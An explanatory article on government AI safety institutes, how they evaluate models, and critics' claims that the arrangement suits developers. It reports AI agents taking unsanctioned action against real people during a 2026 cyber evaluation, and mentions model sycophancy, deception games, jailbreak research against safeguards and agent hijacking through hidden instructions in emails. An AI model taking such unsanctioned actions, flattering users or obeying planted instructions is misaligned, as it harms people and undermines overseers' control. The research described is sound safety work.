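# Did government AI safety institutes adopt a way of testing AI that suits developers?

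## What safety institutes are and what a model evaluation is

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that studies the safety of advanced AI. The United Kingdom launched the first one in November 2023, at the AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own that month, and Japan followed in February 2024. The institutes are best known for testing the most capable AI models (the trained programs inside products such as ChatGPT), sometimes before the public can use them. For this they depend on developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the models. In Britain and America, those companies give government testers access to their models voluntarily.

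Critics argue that this kind of testing suits developers and has drawn governments away from harder questions about who pays when AI causes harm, how few firms control the technology, and what happens where people use it. Defenders reply that testing was the fastest way for governments to gain expertise in a field they barely understood, and that industry did not persuade them to adopt it.

### The first three institutes

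*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together and identifies three traits they share. They are technical institutions within government. They have a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, which leaves most other AI policy to other departments. They have no regulatory powers, so their staff can warn a developer about a model but cannot fine the developer or stop the release.

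Which models count as "advanced" changes over time. The declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park refers to general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones of the day, so a model that qualified in 2023 would not qualify now.

The British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, and Japan's is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry. When Araujo and colleagues wrote in October 2024, only the British institute had published much on concrete evaluations. The Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own, and it planned to use what its partners abroad produced. The European Union's AI Office also evaluates models,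 but Araujo and colleagues treat it as a different kind of body because it also regulates the European AI market.

In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the British institute, AISI, described itself as "not a regulator" and said that it was not responsible for release decisions and did not aim to call any system safe. *Our First Year*, by its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, repeats that the tests are not "government safety certificates". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) draws a contrast with car safety, where the US road-safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. A safety institute runs comparable tests and publishes some of the results, but it has no power to prescribe anything.

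All three bodies began as AI Safety Institutes, and two have since changed their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and kept the abbreviation AISI. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025; Carvao (2025) dates the announcement to the 3rd. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet*, 2026). By mid-October CAISI had become NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published work still carries the name CAISI.

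### How an evaluation runs

A model evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, run on the model itself and not on a product in use. The Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain interviewed 16 experts from companies, universities and civil society for *Under the radar?* (2024). Some used "evaluation" only for tests of a model and its outputs, while others included studies of what happens once people are using the model. The dispute about safety institutes concerns evaluations in the narrower sense.

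Evaluators distinguish between a model's capabilities, or what it can do, and its propensities, or what it tends to do, and they need different tests for each. For example, a model may be capable of writing discriminatory text but, after further training, refuse almost every time.

In one of its first evaluations, the British institute tested whether a language model gives teenagers different career advice depending on their sex or their parents' jobs. This evaluation is a good example to walk through because nothing about it is secret or dangerous.

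An evaluation starts with the choice of a risk. AISI's opening agenda covered misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on society, systems that act on their own, and the strength of developers' safeguards. The career test came under effects on society. The institute said it had picked risks that were significant and plausible, and for which it had in-house expertise or could find a partner that did. Its agenda therefore depended partly on the skills available. The institute could not test every model, so it chose among them by rough signs of risk, such as the computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be.

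The next step is to write the tasks. For the career test, the researchers made up profiles of teenagers with various academic interests, hobbies and personalities, and varied their sex and their parents' occupations. Tasks for a cyber-attack take more work to write. Experts at Trail of Bits, a security firm, divided an attack into stages and each stage into separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or getting data out. Evaluators often keep their tasks confidential because a developer could otherwise train a model on them. The Ada Lovelace Institute likens this to seeing the exam paper before the exam.

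Next the evaluators need access to the model. For a published model, an account may be enough. Before release, only the developer can provide access, and the version it chooses matters because a model can give very different results with and without its safety filters.

Once they have access, the evaluators try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the evaluator asked badly, so evaluators reword their instructions, give the model tools, or train it a little further on specialised data (fine-tuning). They usually want to know what a moderately determined person could get the model to do, rather than everything it might conceivably do. The career test was meant to measure a propensity rather than an ability, so it mainly needed to be realistic. The researchers set the model up as the teenage user's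 "friend", as some existing apps do, and had it recommend a career based on what it had learned about the user during the friendship.

Scoring depends on the task. In a May update, AISI (2024) listed three measures: whether the model complied with a harmful request, whether an answer was correct, and whether the model completed a task such as a coding challenge. The institute used a second language model to grade some of the results and, where necessary, compared its marks with human graders' marks on a sample. The career test only required counting the model's recommendations. For a teenager who liked French and History and had affluent parents, 93% of its recommendations were for diplomat and 4% for historian. For one with the same interests but less affluent parents, diplomat fell to 13% and historian rose to 74%.

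The last step is interpreting the results, and most of the arguments start there. The career figures are damning for that model and that profile, but they do not measure how many real teenagers ask a chatbot for such advice, or how many would take it. Capability scores have the same gap. AISI found that language models' accuracy on a set of 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, but this does not show what a malicious user could do with the answers. In the cyber study, experts scored models against expert performance, but nobody measured how people would do without a model. The institute therefore concluded only that there "may be" a limited number of tasks on which a model would help a novice.

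### Benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies

Three methods come up often in this debate. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that yields a score, so that evaluators can compare one model with another. BBQ, a well-known benchmark for social bias, includes a short story in which a man and a woman are both late for a board meeting. Evaluators ask the model which of them was the secretary, though the story doesn't contain the answer. They compare the probabilities the model gives to "man" and "woman" over many such items to see whether it leans in one direction. A good score shows only that the model did well on these questions, not that it is free of bias.

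Benchmarks are attractive mainly because a computer can run them. Ilott and Leung describe asking a model hundreds of questions to assess it quickly, and the institute uses the results to decide what its experts should examine more closely. The practice is still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide from the American body, which took comments on the guide until the end of March 2026.

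In red teaming, people attack a system to find its flaws. NIST has a harmless version in ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme outside the safety institute. Developers supply a chatbot that knows a television series well but must not give away later episodes, and the red team tries to make it reveal the ending. The spoilers stand in for any information that a system ought to guard. In its briefing slides, NIST suggests asking outright for the major plot points, asking about them indirectly, and trying to override the chatbot's protections. In 2023, the British institute and a partner firm, Faculty AI, red-teamed the actual safeguards on language models. Basic prompting broke the safeguards immediately, and more sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours.

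A human uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. Suppose researchers wanted to know whether a chatbot helps beginners fix bicycle gears. They would randomly split volunteers into two groups, give one group the chatbot and a search engine and the other only the search engine, and count how many bicycles each group had fixed after an hour. The difference between the groups is the uplift. The institutes run such studies on potentially harmful tasks, with novices or computer science undergraduates as volunteers.

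Such studies are slow, but unlike a benchmark, they measure whether a model adds anything to what users could find by searching the web. A model can answer every benchmark question correctly and still add nothing. In its early research, AISI found that models and web search often gave users about the same level of information. Where models had an advantage, it was in coaching and troubleshooting. They were also often wrong, so a novice might do worse with a model than without one. There are still few agreed methods for these studies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft guide ("SI" is super intelligence), and the American body began taking comments on it only on 24 November 2026.

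### Model, system and product

Much of the disagreement is about what exactly the evaluators have tested. GPT-4 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built on it. A system adds filters that screen what users type and what the model produces, and tools such as a calculator or a search engine. A product in use also involves the people who use the system, the organisation that offers it and the purpose it serves. Together with safeguards such as the filters, these make up the deployment context.

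For example, a streaming service might want a television chatbot for its viewers. The underlying model was trained on a vast amount of internet text, including plot summaries, so an evaluator who asks the model on its own how the last season of a series ends will get the answer. The evaluator will correctly note that the model can spoil the ending.

The streaming service then builds a system. It tells the model not to discuss later episodes, records how far each viewer has watched, and adds a filter that blocks any reply about events after that point. The system now politely refuses to answer the same question. A red team might need an afternoon to get past these safeguards, or might fail.

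Once people start to use the system, two sisters share an account, and the older one is a season ahead. When the younger one asks about a character, the system checks the account's viewing history, which includes the episode in which he dies, and tells her about his death. Every component worked as designed. No test of the model would have revealed this failure, and a test of the system might well have missed it too, unless someone had thought of shared accounts.

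ARIA's designers built their trial around this problem. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing: model testing to confirm claimed capabilities, red teaming to stress-test applications, and field testing to see how people engage with AI in regular use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for the spoiler, meal planner and travel guide scenarios. The trial was small and its scenarios were deliberately tame, but it showed that one programme can run all three levels and combine expert judgements with the impressions of ordinary testers.

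A result from the bare model overstates the danger if the system's filter would have caught the bad answer, and understates it if the system gives the model tools that the evaluators did not, or if a customer's fine-tuning weakens the safety training. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that even quite small fine-tuning changes can weaken that training. Safety institutes also test parts of the wider system, as when AISI's staff attack a developer's safeguards or test an agent (a model that can take actions of its own) with a web browser. In 2024, studies of how people interact with AI, and of its wider effects on society, were rare compared with tests centred on the model.

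## The critique stated premise by premise, and who holds each part

Critics of the safety institutes start from this imbalance between tests of models and studies of how people use them. No single critic has published the whole case, but their separate complaints fit together into one argument:

1. Safety institutes made model evaluation their main work.
2. Model evaluations cannot show that AI is safe in use.
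3. The arrangement favours developers.
4. It displaced work on liability (the legal duty to pay for harm that one's product or conduct causes), market structure (how many firms control AI models, chips, data and distribution) and deployment context.
5. Governments should therefore rebuild the institutes.

### What the conclusion needs

A reader can reject the claims about developers and displaced work and still reach the conclusion. If the institutes mostly test models, and such tests cannot show that AI is safe in use, then the public learns less from a good result than it may seem to. The argument also assumes, though critics seldom say so, that vouching for safety in use is the institutes' job. AISI describes its own job more narrowly and does not aim to call any system safe. Someone who accepts that description can fully agree with the critics about the limits of testing and conclude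 that a different body should assess safety in use.

The claim about developers supports a different reform, giving governments legal powers over access, because better tests will not help much if developers decide what the testers see.

The displacement claim gives the least support for rebuilding the institutes. Even if testing did draw officials away from liability law, a government could hire more lawyers in its justice ministry without changing the institute. The claim is also the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing what governments did with what they would have done without an institute.

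### Three ways to favour a developer

"Favours developers" can mean that developers chose the arrangement, that they control it, or that they profit from it. Suppose a town council inspects restaurant kitchens by appointment only. The council may have chosen appointments because it has only two inspectors and wants to avoid wasted trips, in which case the restaurants did not choose the system. But they control the date, so they can clean a dirty kitchen the night before. Whether they profit varies. A clean restaurant gains customers from the inspection sticker in its window, and a restaurant with mice that passes may gain even more for a while.

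Each meaning needs different evidence. To show that developers chose model testing, a critic has to find out who proposed it to ministers and what the ministers were already planning. Whether developers control the testing depends on the terms of access, such as which version of a model the testers get and who decides what they may publish. Whether developers profit depends on what they would have faced otherwise. Testing is a burden compared with no regulation, so they gain only if it took the place of something more demanding, such as a licensing law.

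The most serious charge is regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. Evidence that the industry profits from the body's work does not prove capture on its own, just as vaccine manufacturers' profits from vaccination programmes do not prove that health ministries work for them.

### Who says that model tests fall short

Two texts from 2024 make this complaint most fully. The first is *Safety first?*, a blog post the Ada Lovelace Institute published on 17 May, days before the second AI summit, in Seoul. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* credits the post to Davies, Strait and Birtwistle. They write that model evaluation had become "the dominant approach" of the safety institutes within half a year of the Bletchley summit, though they give no count of projects or staff. After speaking to "dozens" of people who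 work on evaluations, and to experts on safety in other industries such as pharmaceuticals, they concluded that AISI's approach was "failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe", mainly because safety depends on where and how people use a system.

The longer report, *Under the radar?*, followed in July and is milder. The Ada Lovelace Institute based it on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts. Four worked for developers, four for independent evaluation organisations, and the other eight came under "academia and civil society", a category that included an independent consultant and someone from a government body. The interviews took place between January and April 2024 according to the executive summary, or between December 2023 and February 2024 according to the methodology chapter. Either way, AISI was less than six months old, so the interviewees were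 mostly describing evaluations by companies and universities. Their testimony is good evidence about the field, but much weaker evidence about the institutes, which had only just joined it.

According to the footnotes, 13 of the 16 interviewees held that an evaluation can show a model to be unsafe but cannot prove it safe. They include all four independent evaluators and two of the four interviewees who work for developers. AISI concedes much the same in its own disclaimers, so few people in this debate defend the opposite view.

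The Ada Lovelace Institute still considers evaluations a valuable tool that is "worth developing further", and its report recommends investing in the science behind them. The report ranks three possible government uses, from most to least workable: exploring what new models can do, investigating a particular model or company, and deciding whether to license a model for sale. It compares good governance to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which one slice covers the holes in another. Model evaluation is one slice, and others include incident reporting and monitoring after release. The report also recommends clear liability rules alongside testing, and its main argument does not attribute the lack of such rules to testing.

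Amba Kak had already made the point about use at Bletchley. She is executive director of the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation best known for its work on the power of large technology companies. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), she told the assembled leaders that laboratory study was not enough and that AI systems need examining "in the contexts in which they are used".

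### Who says that the arrangement favours developers

In *Safety first?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute reports that, according to "many evaluators", current evaluation practices suit companies better than the public or regulators. This is the most direct statement of the charge in the two texts, but the evidence for it is thin. The full report, published two months later, attributes the view to one independent evaluator, identified in a footnote only as P15.

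Two other passages in the Ada Lovelace Institute's report make nearly the same point. In one, "many interviewees" see a fundamental disconnect between evaluations and what policymakers need, but the footnote again lists only P15. The other raises the concern that evaluations from industry and universities do not match the needs of regulators and the public, and cites four people: P15, an academic, a consultant and a developer's employee. The executive summary generalises this into a finding that evaluations appear to serve "corporate needs or academic curiosity". Because it includes academic curiosity, that finding is broader than a charge of favouring developers. The interviews best support the complaint that nobody was designing evaluations for regulators.

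On the published evidence, the blog post's "many evaluators" refers to one evaluator, who was talking about the whole field and not about AISI's tests. Other evaluators may have made the same point, since the blog post followed conversations with more people than the 16. The footnotes also record only who raised a point, so an interviewee who did not raise it may still have agreed. The loose use of the plural sometimes favours AISI too: the report attributes to "interviewees" the view that AISI's early work showed promise, and the footnote there also lists one person, P2.

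The blog post has better evidence that developers control the arrangement. They decide whether AISI sees a model before release, and even then its testers usually just prompt the model, without seeing its training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares this to testing drugs against standards set by the manufacturer alone. The comparison goes too far, because AISI chooses the risks it studies and writes many of its own tasks. But AISI has no right to access models and no power to block their release. The post describes early access as a commitment that the British government "secured" from developers, and does not claim that developers chose this system.

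AI Now's statements about the institutes are also mainly about control. Kak spoke on 2 November 2023, just after the prime minister announced the companies' testing commitments. Kak called the momentum towards independent testing "great", but added that a voluntary deal would stay fragile until lawmakers put it into national rules. Kak also asked whether the evaluators would have enough access, money and legal protection, and wanted enforceable consequences when they found harm. These full remarks are less warm than a short notice on the AI Now Institute's website, according to which Kak "praised" the commitments.

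In February 2025, AISI changed its name and announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. In response, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed the signs that AISI might investigate the risks of using advanced models in defence, but warned against superficial scrutiny and asked for evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships" (Khlaaf 2025). Taken literally, that would rule out most of AISI's pre-deployment testing, which depends on agreements with developers. In an AI Now statement on military uses of AI, Khlaaf also defended established evaluation methods and objected that they were giving way to vague claims about capabilities that fail to meet "even the most basic safety thresholds".

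The case that developers profit comes mostly from academics. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use evaluations much as they use lobbying, to secure friendlier rules. They describe a loop:

- Developers present evaluations as rigorous enough to show when a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. A voluntary promise to add safeguards at that level then looks sufficient.
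- Developers also present the science of evaluation as too young to be the basis for law.
- Companies, universities and governments therefore put money into the science. Their work makes evaluations look more rigorous, and the voluntary promises look better still.

Yew and Judge support this with quotations from Anthropic and OpenAI. In a 2024 letter about a Californian AI safety bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the youth of the field "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that evaluation practices were "nascent" and that official efforts should go into maturing them. Yew and Judge fear that a safety institute, with AISI as their main example, could end up reassuring the public about a system that companies run for themselves.

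The quotations show that developers found the state of the science useful when they argued against binding law, but not that any government took up testing for that reason. Yew and Judge write mostly about what evaluations "can" do, and they say they are not calling the techniques ineffective. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* starts from a quite different worry, human extinction, but also concludes that evaluations, including AISI's, ended up helping AI companies.

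### Who says that testing displaced other work

The main source for this claim is *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits*, which the AI Now Institute published in 2023, months before the first safety institute opened. It is about audits, which are checks on an automated system by the company that built it, a contractor or an outsider. Many of the audits it discusses look for bias, for example in facial recognition or predictive policing.

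The AI Now Institute argues that an audit requires a company to inspect, document and disclose but usually doesn't forbid anything, so the company can treat it as a routine business expense. Industry therefore objects less to audits than to prohibitions, and politicians find audit requirements easier to pass. At a congressional hearing in 2022, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce called prescriptive regulation premature and endorsed voluntary frameworks like NIST's. AI Now also argues that campaigners and officials work on improving audits and put less effort into asking whether a system would be just even if it worked perfectly, or whether the company behind it has too much power. It concludes that audits were "displacing structural approaches".

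AI Now cites a 2020 report on auditing, co-written by the Ada Lovelace Institute, as one example of this misplaced effort. So the two organisations that supply most of the critique of safety institutes disagreed about how much attention such checks deserve.

Part of the argument applies to model evaluations as well as audits, since both concentrate on technical performance and ignore the developer's business model. Other parts apply poorly to safety institutes. AI Now complained that companies were taking the lead in auditing, that auditors could limit their work to whatever threatened the company least, and that the burden fell on poorly funded researchers. A government body with its own staff and budget partly addresses these complaints. AI Now preferred inspections by regulators, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the algorithms of Trivago, a travel website.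 Those inspectors checked whether the company had broken a clear legal standard. A safety institute also has inspectors, but it has no such standard to enforce.

The evidence for displacement is also incomplete, even for audits. AI Now shows that audits were spreading through laws and voluntary frameworks and that industry approved of them, but it gives much less evidence on whether stricter measures on competition or liability would have got further without audits.

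AI Now does not appear to have claimed in any publication that the safety institutes crowded out work on market structure. The nearest thing is Kak's speech at Bletchley, which mostly warned that a handful of companies were entrenching their dominance. But Kak also said that work on competition was gaining momentum outside the summit. President Biden's executive order had just encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider rules for fair competition in AI, and Britain's competition authority had reported on language models. The *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* (2025) returns to the dominance of large companies, describing AI as "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". Anyone who cites AI Now for the claim about crowding out is combining a claim about audits with a separate worry about power.

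Yew and Judge mention the institutes, but their claim is narrower. They argue that companies use evaluations to steer regulators away from mandatory requirements and towards voluntary standards, which undermines binding law in general. They do not single out competition policy. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that company research concentrates on testing and adjusting models before release. It calls for more study of products already on the market. This supports the idea of an imbalance, but only in the companies' own research.

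### Who wants the institutes rebuilt

In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to work within a system of regulators and to have legal powers, including the power to block a release. The institute has since become more complimentary about AISI's work, but it still objects to AISI's lack of powers. In a July 2026 report, summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), it credits AISI with "world-class technical capacity" but objects that AISI still relies on companies' cooperation and has too little connection to anyone who can act on its findings. The institute now asks for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article by a Google-sponsored policy fellow at an American think tank, also quotes the institute calling AISI's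 work "world-leading".

The emphasis has therefore moved from what the tests miss to what happens after them. The Ada Lovelace Institute is still interested in deployment, however, and in May 2026 it published *Measuring Up*, a report on AI in public services. According to Horton (2026), in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, the institute warned that the British government lacks ways to tell whether its oversight of AI is working. AI Now does not seem to have published a new position on the safety institutes in 2026.

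By then the complaint about powers had spread beyond these two organisations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call AISI "highly effective" but note that it still depends on developers' goodwill. A day after their article, on 18 November, the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It identifies ten gaps in Britain's approach, including statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, a power to stop dangerous activity, and liability and redress. None of the ten headings mentions market structure.

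## How much of the institutes' work is model testing

The Ada Lovelace Institute claimed that model evaluation dominates the institutes' work but gave no count. The British and American institutes both publish lists of their work, so we can make a rough count. Evaluation is the largest category in both countries, although its share in Britain fell sharply in 2025 before rising again.

### The British institute's posts

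UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 97 posts from 5 February 2024 to 26 October 2026. The table counts each post once, under its main subject, judged from its title and one-line summary. Evaluation includes work on the software and statistics that evaluators use. Alignment research is work on making models act as their developers intend. The same row includes AI control, which is work on limiting the damage if alignment fails, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting.

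| Main subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 26 October) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and its tools | 10 | 10 | 24 | 44 |
| Safeguards | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Alignment, control and safety cases | 2 | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| Human influence and effects on society | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Standards | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grants | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Organisational news and other | 8 | 5 | 6 | 19 |
| All posts | 23 | 33 | 41 | 97 |

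Excluding organisational and miscellaneous posts, 44 of the remaining 78 (56%) are about evaluation. The share was 10 of 15 in 2024, 10 of 28 in 2025 and 24 of 35 in 2026. In 2025, AISI published slightly more posts on safeguards and alignment combined than on evaluation.

Much of the growth in 2026 came from tests of cyber-attack skills. AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks. It also found that recent open-weight models (models that anyone can download) performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A few posts are about problems the testing itself caused. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI published an incident report, an account of its new security measures and a study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had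 behaved that way.

### Where the sorting is arguable

A stricter count would exclude about half of the 44 posts, which describe tools, methods or the running of tests and give no result for a particular model. One introduces optstop, a program that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough. It is included because software like this has little use outside testing.

A looser count would include the eight posts on safeguards, since several of them describe attacks on models' defences, and would raise evaluation to 52 of 78 posts, or two thirds. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, from February 2026, is an automated technique for getting past the best-defended systems. AISI's team labels don't show whether safeguards work counts as evaluation, because "Red Team" appears on both the jailbreaking post and a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out unsanctioned attacks in simulations.

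Posts are also a poor measure of effort, because a short announcement counts as much as a long experiment. AISI tests more than it publishes. According to CEPA, it has evaluated more than 30 advanced models, and before GPT-5's release in 2025 it found over a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons. All were fixed before the release, yet none of the 97 posts is devoted to GPT-5. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, withholds the details of its work on "dual-use science", meaning useful scientific abilities that can be misused. The true share of testing is therefore probably higher than the share in the table.

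UK AISI's own account of its priorities supports this. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) describes building the capacity to assess risks empirically as the institute's "core work" and presents its first three "products": safety tests, a software platform for running such tests, and an international survey of the science of AI risk.

The critics could more confidently make the broader claim that AISI mostly studies models. Of the 78 posts, 63 are about evaluation, safeguards or alignment. Some of this work covers the deployment context, since a safety case has to include where and how a system will run. But only ten posts are mainly about AI's influence on people or its effects on society.

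### AISI's studies of people

Of those ten posts, five report evidence about people or about AI in use:

- In September 2024, AISI published a study of whether people want AI to be more human-like. Its research agenda describes a survey of over a thousand people on the subject, in which most British respondents agreed that AI should refrain from expressing emotions and should disclose that it is not human.
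- In September 2025, it reported a large study of people who use chatbots for political information, and asked whether the chatbots inform or mislead them.
- In December 2025, the journal *Science* published AISI's large-scale experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive.
- In February 2026, AISI and the government's new Future of Work Unit reported a pilot study of how much AI models increase workers' productivity on common tasks.
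- In spring 2026, it analysed 177,000 tools that AI agents use, to learn what tasks the agents are performing.

The analysis of agent tools comes closest to what the critics have asked for, because it starts from what agents do in the world. The persuasion experiments measure an effect on people, but in a setting the researchers control. UK AISI says its work on human influence is mainly laboratory studies with human users.

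One of these studies used a guessing game in which a "detective" chats with a "target" and tries to work out the target's gender. The target has instructions either to be honest or to deceive. An AI system can play either part, so the researchers can compare it with people at both lying and spotting lies. Because the outcome depends on how a person responds, they can learn something from the game that they couldn't learn from any set of exam questions. They still can't learn much from it about how often chatbots deceive their customers.

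Two other posts in this group report model evaluations on social subjects. RealityTest, a benchmark from June 2026, tests whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when someone asks. AISI based its questions on how real users probe a system's identity, and it covers five languages in text and speech. *Ask Don't Tell*, from April 2026, is about sycophancy, models' tendency to flatter users or agree with them. AISI found that the way a user phrases a message affects how sycophantic the answer is. Both studies draw on real conversations to make a test more realistic, but they measure the model's behaviour and not what happens to the user afterwards.

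In the agenda, AISI also announced a new line of work for 2025, "societal resilience". It planned to track how businesses, organisations and individuals use AI, using data, interviews, case studies and field observations. It listed possible problems such as overreliance on AI, markets that become unstable when many agents interact, and changes in the labour market. By October 2026 AISI had published some of this deployment research, including the study of agent tools, but far less than it had published on cyber-attacks.

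### The systemic safety grants

AISI has also paid other people to study AI in use. Its chair wrote in the May 2024 progress report that many risks would come from "the deployment of the model in a given context". The Ada Lovelace Institute's blog post had criticised AISI's approach on the same point three days earlier. AISI promised a new programme in response, and two days after the report, the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* announced up to £8.5 million for research into "systemic AI safety". UK AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* defines this as work on the broader risks of deployment, beyond the capabilities of individual models.

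The first phase had a budget of £4 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, and the government planned further phases. Universities, businesses and non-profits sent in more than 300 applications. Over 150 external reviewers narrowed these to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI made the final choice. In April 2025 it announced 20 projects, each with a grant of up to £200,000.

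The winners listed in UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* were working on matters that a test of a bare model would miss:

- Newtons Tree, a company, received money to study how clinics can adopt and oversee language models.
- The science centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and a partner looked at AI in high-hazard industries.
- Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London led a project on how workplaces can counter AI risks.
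- Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham set out to develop ways of investigating AI incidents and learning from them.

Some projects were closer to the usual work. Several studied how AI agents cooperate or compete in games, and one looked for ways to certify agents that operate a computer.

Findings from the projects were due within 12 months. In its posts up to late October 2026, AISI has neither announced a second round of these grants nor presented findings from the first. Some of the purpose survived in a later scheme, the Challenge Fund. The UK government listed "strengthening our society against emerging threats" among the fund's aims, alongside technical work on alignment and human oversight. But more money went to the Alignment Project, which AISI runs with a coalition of partners. By February 2026 it had £27 million, more than three times the £8.5 million originally promised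 for systemic safety, and was funding 60 projects on making AI systems behave as intended.

The grants show that AISI did not ignore deployment. They also suggest that it saw deployment as a subject for outside researchers and kept model testing for its own staff.

### The narrower British remit

When the British government renamed the institute in February 2025, it dropped bias from the remit. The new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*. The institute's May agenda covers six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. AISI also mentioned child sexual abuse material as an emerging concern, and in December it described its work with others to prevent the creation and spread of such material.

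AISI had already moved away from bias before the change. It did test for bias early on, when it found that a model giving career advice steered richer and poorer teenagers towards different jobs. But the tests it ran in April 2024 covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. None of the 97 posts has the word "bias" in its title or summary, before or after the new name. The government mostly confirmed a choice that AISI had made in its first months. The change therefore gives the critics less support than it seems to, although bias does depend heavily on where an organisation uses a system and on whom.

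The narrower remit did not bring more testing, at least at first. In 2025, evaluation had its smallest share of AISI's output, and AISI added societal resilience to its agenda. An institute can study fewer kinds of harm while using a wider range of methods. Critics sometimes conflate the complaint that AISI studies too few harms with the complaint that it relies too heavily on testing models, but AISI could have tested models for bias every week and still learned little about their use in a real recruitment office.

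### The American institute

The American record is shorter. NIST lists 21 items from late 2024 to November 2026 for CAISI, its predecessor and its successor. Sorted in the same way, they are seven model evaluations, four pieces on how to evaluate, five other guides and standards projects, and five notices about partnerships or organisation. Of the 16 items with technical content, 11 are therefore about evaluation. The list is incomplete, since it omits one of the two joint tests of American models that AISI recorded for late 2024.

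All five model evaluations that CAISI has listed since it was renamed in June 2025 are of Chinese models. Two are of DeepSeek models, two are of Z.ai models, and one, done jointly with AISI, is of Kimi K3. CAISI may still be testing American models. In a March 2026 overview, NIST (2026) describes three agreements with leading developers that give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release and let it share the results confidentially. CEPA reports that the US government has run a classified benchmarking process since June 2026. The published list probably understates American testing even more than the British list understates British testing.

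Much of the remaining work also serves evaluation. All four posts on NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* are about evaluation or red teaming. NIST lists six official tasks for CAISI, the successor body, and four of them consist mainly of running or coordinating evaluations. The other two are to help write guidelines and voluntary standards, and to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome" regulation. CAISI must concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cyber-attacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

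Some of CAISI's evaluations cover more than the model alone. For its tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, CAISI built an imitation of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files. An agent that reads an email containing such instructions does so in conditions somewhat like those of an ordinary office, except that no employee is there to notice a problem.

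CAISI has also worked more directly on deployment. It has published a review of the methods and difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release, based on workshops with practitioners and a literature survey. It has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI at the point of purchase. It has also asked people in health care, finance and education what keeps them from using AI. According to GovCIO's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, one such project aims to reduce the barriers to adopting AI agents. The project could produce useful knowledge about AI in hospitals and schools, but it is meant to increase use, whereas the critics want governments to find out whom that use harms.

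The American government also narrowed the subjects NIST covers. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its general guide to managing AI risks. In March 2026 NIST still listed the revised guide as future work. Unlike the British change, this one applied to guidance for all kinds of organisations rather than to the safety institute.

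### ARIA

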